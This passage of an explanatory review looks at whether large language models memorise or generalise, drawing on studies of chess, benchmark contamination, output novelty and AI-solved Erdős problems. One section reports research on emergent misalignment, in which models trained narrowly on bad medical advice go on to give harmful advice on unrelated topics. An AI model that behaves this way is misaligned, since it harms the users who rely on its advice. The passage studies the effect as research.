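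Arithmetic performance may have dropped because the model had memorised many sums, or because it uses precise circuits that few other tasks need. Both would have low average curvature, so the study doesn't distinguish between them. Many narrow heuristics and table entries would fit the result well. The choice of layers to edit may also matter, because layers 23 to 25 are in the part of the network where other models turn a sum into an answer.

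*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), a study of image generators, found a similar limit to a related measure, the curvature of the loss with respect to the image. In that study, the curvature could show when a model had shifted to memorising, but not how often it copied a particular image.

### Broad change from narrow training

Fine-tuning can also test whether training tends to produce general circuits, because models sometimes generalise from it in unwanted ways. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave on a much wider range of prompts. For example, a model trained only on bad medical advice might also start giving harmful advice about money. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites 2025 studies by Turner and colleagues and by Soligo and colleagues that found the effect across model families and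 sizes, even when fine-tuning used a single rank-1 adapter. Such an adapter can add only one fixed pattern to a layer's output, in an amount that depends on the input.

Even this small adapter could learn a narrow solution by adding its pattern only when a question is about medicine. But every question in the training set is about medicine, so the data doesn't reward learning that restriction. The efficiency theory of grokking suggests that training should also favour a broad solution if it needs a smaller change to the weights, so narrow solutions that fit equally well should be hard to find.

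Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for narrow solutions by varying the learning schedule on a single narrow dataset. They found no strong run that behaved better on broad questions while fitting the training data as well or better. This is consistent with a preference for the broad solution, but varying the schedule is an indirect way to search for a narrow one and may have missed it. They also found that fine-tuning shifted the model's internal activity in similar ways on training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. From the activity before fine-tuning, they could predict how badly the model would later do on particular questions, so the spread to unrelated questions seems to depend partly on similarities the model had already learned.

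The effect may also be less stable than it looks. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but most of this came from a difference in response length. When the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the content, they could push the models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour. A general change in a model's values shouldn't depend so much on something as superficial as length.

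Misalignment is also hard to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes work in which measured misalignment changed substantially when different judges scored the same outputs. The usual measure also doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of capability, so a model that has only become worse at many tasks could appear to have drawn a broad lesson from narrow training.

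## How new is what large models produce?

Another way to study how a model generalises is to compare its outputs with its training data. If the data contain a very similar passage, game or proof, the model may have copied it. If they don't, it must have recombined what it learned or worked out something new. Only a few models have public training data that researchers can search, so evidence about the largest models comes mainly from testing them on problems that are unlikely to be in their training data.

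### Searching for copied words

In *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) checked the output of four kinds of language model against the text they were trained on. Three were trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia, and the fourth was GPT-2. Each model continued 1,000 passages, and the researchers compared these continuations with the original human-written ones.

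In the Wikipedia models' text, 2 to 3% of the word pairs were new, compared with 6% in the human text. Of the three-word sequences, 17 to 22% were new, compared with 31% in the human text. But longer sequences were almost always new, and those of more than six words were new more often than in the human text. In one model's output, 74% of the sentences had a grammatical structure that no training sentence had. GPT-2 also invented words, such as "Swissified" and "IKEA-ness", by joining familiar parts.

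New long sequences are weaker evidence of generalisation than they seem. If every word had ten familiar successors, a model could write a billion different ten-word sequences from one starting word without producing a new word pair, and a text of 103 million words can't contain them all. Comparing the models with human authors is more informative. The models kept closer to familiar wording than human authors did over two or three words, but not over whole sentences.

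The models also occasionally copied long passages. GPT-2 reproduced some passages of more than 1,000 words from its training data word for word. Copied passages of at least 100 words had usually appeared many times in the training data. For example, the Wikipedia data included 159 formulaic articles about the Boat Race, a rowing competition, and one passage that all three models trained on Wikipedia copied appears 56 times in the data. One would expect this if training strengthens a stored text each time it recurs.

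The results also depend on how the models choose words. In the main experiment, they picked each word at random from the 40 most likely candidates. When McCoy and colleagues allowed less likely words, the text became more novel, but its estimated quality fell.

### Searching for copied ideas

A search for identical words misses paraphrases. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Un-Attributability*, count an output as new only if the training data contain no passage with a similar meaning. They tested SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small language models with public training data. Their program finds the 100 training passages closest in meaning to an output and then uses a more precise comparison to pick the best match. The score is

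similarity of the output to its best match ÷ similarity of human text to its best match,

where the human text comes from outside the training data. If the two similarities are 0.6 and 0.75, the score is 0.8, and the output counts as newer than the human text.

When SmolLM and SmolLM2 continued a document from its first 1,000 tokens, SmolLM's text was about as novel as the human author's and SmolLM2's was slightly less novel. Without a document to continue, both models produced text closer to their training data than the human text was, especially in short outputs. Correct answers to school mathematics problems were about as novel as the reference solutions. On questions about common misconceptions, most models' correct answers were more novel than the reference answers.

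Low similarity can also mean an answer is dubious. In one example that Davydov and colleagues counted as new and correct, a model answered that swallowed gum can block the digestive system, while the reference answer was that it passes through. The measure also compares an output with only one training passage at a time. An answer that takes one idea from each of three documents may have no close match, so a good score doesn't show whether the model recombined fragments or applied a general rule.

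Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, addressed the problem of quality by combining it with originality in one score:

novelty = 2 × originality × quality / (originality + quality).

Originality is the share of four- to six-word sequences that don't occur in the training data, and quality is a rating by GPT-4o, rescaled from 0 to 1. Nonsense with an originality of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 gets a combined score of only 0.18. GPT-4o's ratings correlated moderately with human ratings, at 0.53 to 0.62.

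Researchers gave OLMo and Pythia models 250 prompts for each of three tasks: finishing a story, writing a line of poetry and solving a practical problem with unusual tools. Models not trained to follow instructions scored below the human references on average. With that training, OLMo 7B did better than the references on poetry. Its lines were of similar quality, and 71% of their five-word sequences were new, compared with 36% in the human lines. It still did much worse than the references on the tool problems, where its quality score was 0.62, compared with their 0.91.

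Davydov and colleagues found that the smaller SmolLM2 models produced more novel text, while Padmakumar and colleagues found that larger models usually scored higher for novelty. These results may not conflict, because the higher scores came mostly from better quality, which Davydov and colleagues didn't include in their measure. Both groups found that training models to follow instructions made their text more novel. An earlier study of a "creativity index" found the opposite for a similar kind of training, perhaps because it searched a general collection of internet text rather than the models' own training data.

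### Chess positions that nobody has played

Companies keep the training data of their most capable models secret, so outsiders have to guess which problems are familiar to the models. Chess makes this easier, because databases record how often people have reached each position. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) tested whether five language models could find the best move in 1,500 positions, 500 at each of three levels of familiarity.

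The known positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. To create the unplayed positions, a program made ten random legal moves for each side from the starting position and discarded any result that was in the database. For the random positions, it scattered the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side over the board. A chess engine measured how much each chosen move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. Losses were capped at 1,000, and an illegal move counted as 1,000.

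| Model | Known positions | Unplayed positions | Random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | about 51 | about 493 | about 846 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 12 | about 72 | 299 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended reasoning | 35 | 434 | 830 |

(The approximate figures follow from the averages and percentages that Pleiss and colleagues report.)

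All the models played worse as the positions became less familiar. This drop in move quality is hard to interpret, because random positions may be harder and nobody has tested human players on the same ones. The illegal moves are better evidence, because the rules are the same in every position. Gemini's share of illegal moves rose from 0.2% in known positions to 51.6% in random ones, and Claude's rose from 2.2% to 72.0%. Nearly half of Claude's illegal moves were in invalid notation, but the pattern also held when the researchers read the moves in a second notation.

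A model that had fully learned the rules shouldn't break them more often on a strange board, so these models seem to have learned them partly as habits that work in ordinary games. Neural networks in general don't have this limit. Leela Chess Zero, a network that learned only by playing against itself, lost an average of just 25 over all the positions, though it had the advantage of searching ahead and considering only legal moves.

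Newer models improved mostly in familiar positions. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the average loss fell by 70% in known positions, 11% in unplayed ones and 6% in random ones. Reasoning helped much more, cutting GPT-5's average loss by about 0.4 pawns per move in known positions and nearly 5.5 in random ones, where the model had no stored games to retrieve. This fits better with the finding that small transformers can apply familiar operations in new sequences when they write out the steps than with Pleiss and colleagues' suggestion that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation. They base that suggestion on the ratio between GPT-5's losses in random and known positions, which reasoning increased from about 16 to about 25. But GPT-5 already played known positions well, so a small absolute gain there has a large effect on the ratio.

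The study covers models released up to February 2026, mostly run with as little reasoning as possible, so it can't show how current models would do with more reasoning.

### Test questions in the training data

Most benchmarks are public, so their questions and answers can end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. Websites copy them, teachers discuss them, and companies may include similar questions when they fine-tune a model. Suppose a model can solve half of a benchmark's 1,000 questions by itself, but has memorised the answers to a random 200. It will get those 200 right and half of the remaining 800, for a score of 60%. A better model that has memorised no answers and solves 55% will rank below it.

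Under the counterfactual definition of memorisation, the ideal check is to train the model with and without the benchmark. This is too expensive for large models, so researchers look for indirect signs. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on 57 subjects. They found much of the wording and the correct answer for 13.8% of the questions. When they had 100 questions reworded to describe people and things indirectly, the average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%.

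That fall isn't clear evidence of memorisation, because GPT-4o reworded the questions and may have made some harder to understand. DeepSeek-R1 got only 29% of the original questions right, barely better than guessing, which suggests a fault in the test. Reddy and Karmakar estimate that leaked questions add three to five percentage points to scores, but they calculate this with a fixed formula instead of measuring it.

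In another, more persuasive test, they removed one wrong answer from each question and asked the models to supply it. On average, the models gave its exact wording 14% of the time. Knowing the subject helps little with this, although some wrong answers are easy to guess, such as the next number in a series.

Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, tested eight programming models by making small changes to the input that a person would ignore, and measured sensitivity as the largest drop in performance. If a model relies on exact memory, its performance should drop sharply. StarCoder's sensitivity was as high as 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems that was in its training data. Sensitivity was unexpectedly low on two benchmarks that many researchers suspected of contamination, at 0.2 to 0.4 for Defects4J and below 0.1 for CVEFixes. So a benchmark can be public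 without models depending heavily on stored answers. However, a model that does badly from the start has little performance to lose, so low sensitivity doesn't prove that it has learned the general skill.

### Games without instructions

Researchers can avoid most of this problem by creating new tasks and keeping them private. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small game-like environments without instructions, so a model has to experiment to find out what its actions do and how to win. Pleiss and colleagues note that the best models scored below 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. By September, OpenAI had reported a score of 99.9% for its new model in the announcement *GPT-6 Astra*.

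The 99.9% is OpenAI's own figure. If it is right, and the model had never encountered the test games, stored answers can't explain the result. But private games can resemble public ones, and a model trained on thousands of similar games could learn a general strategy for exploring them. That would be real generalisation, but to new games of a familiar kind, much as transformers trained on many regression tasks can solve new ones.

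### Unsolved problems

Unsolved problems are a better test of whether a model can produce something new, because there is no solution to memorise. But researchers have to check that the problems really are unsolved. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in October 2025 an OpenAI vice president claimed GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had in fact found published solutions that a website of Erdős problems had missed.

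*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 open conjectures. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, chose them from 652 open problems, taking only those whose solution, if found by a person, would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of 300 dollars and 72 hours, and could search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none.

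Astra scores 3% on these open problems, far below the 98% that OpenAI reports for it on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems with known answers. The open problems have resisted mathematicians for decades and are probably much harder, so the gap isn't evidence that Astra had memorised the Tier 4 answers. The Lean requirement also lowers the score, since a model can find a correct argument but fail to formalise it.

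Further attempts with larger budgets, which cost over 220,000 dollars altogether, brought Astra's total to five. One of the three additional results concerns a problem Erdős posed in 1931 about sets of n whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. The set 3, 5, 6 and 7 also works, and its largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number never falls below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best earlier construction had brought it down to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that, for any fraction, however small, some sets have a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

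Astra's repeated solutions also show that it wasn't just reproducing one stored proof. It settled one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think each set of solutions contains three distinct arguments.

These problems will become less useful as people and AI systems solve them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October 2026. A model trained on text written after a problem was solved may have the solution in its data, so Epoch suggests leaving out any conjecture solved before the model's training data ended. For the models Epoch had evaluated by 29 October, the latest published end date was June 2026, before any of the 17 were solved.

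### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Many of the 17 solutions came from a set of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which OpenAI published on 6 October 2026. The manuscripts cover 372 groups of results and include claims about well-known problems, such as a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. That is about one published group for every eleven problems, but OpenAI left out results it considered less significant.

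Mathematicians had checked only part of this work by late October. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing them because a sign error in one also affected the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations. An independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the results.

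Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs, which rule out most logical errors. Someone still has to check that the Lean statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters. Both tasks are slow when a paper is badly written. Channel 24's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) relays Melissa Lee's account of a senior colleague who found one manuscript so unclear that he would have rejected it as a referee.

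It can also be hard to trace where an idea came from. Channel 24 reports that two mathematicians who had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas for a solution it announced in September. OpenAI denies this, and a search of published papers couldn't settle such a dispute.

### Known techniques in new arrangements

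Solving an open problem doesn't necessarily require a new technique. Adamczewski and Bloom write that solutions often combine existing ideas, even if the final arrangement is new, and that a famous problem may need only a small change to a known method. They cite a 2026 lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao discussed how far an AI solution depends on earlier literature. At one extreme, the model reproduces a published solution. Towards the other, it applies or recombines known results, which can amount to real research.

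Bloom thinks many of the Erdős problems that AI solved earlier were obscure and needed only simple changes to well-known techniques. He makes an exception for three famous problems, including the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026. Quanta Magazine describes an AI proof from before August that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Within days, mathematicians used related techniques to solve other important problems. This is recombination on a large scale. The problem and the branch of mathematics already existed, but the connection between them was new and useful.

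Astra's solution to the 1931 problem is similar. It uses linear algebra to build a series of matrices (tables of numbers) from which one can construct the sets. While trying to understand the proof, Bloom rewrote it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural. Linear algebra and lattices are both old subjects, but it may take mathematicians some time to decide how much of the argument is new.

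Human work would fail a test that required every part to be new. In McCoy and colleagues' comparison, 94% of the word pairs in the human text were already in the training data, and mathematicians build most proofs from theorems and methods that others have published. Human expertise also depends partly on familiar patterns. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon found that chess masters' advantage in remembering positions largely disappeared when the pieces were placed at random. But people would still be expected to follow the rules of chess on such a board, which the language models often failed to do.

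A fairer comparison would have experts judge human and AI solutions to similar problems without knowing who wrote them. The First Proof project does part of this. Mathematicians contributed ten problems they had already solved but not published, and 30 referees rated 39 submissions for novelty and correctness without knowing where they came from. Submissions for seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade.

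People also chose all the problems in these tests, so a model could settle all 68 conjectures without having to find a question itself. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that finding the right question is often the harder part of mathematics, and they cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who describes his research as looking for the simplest situation that we don't yet understand.
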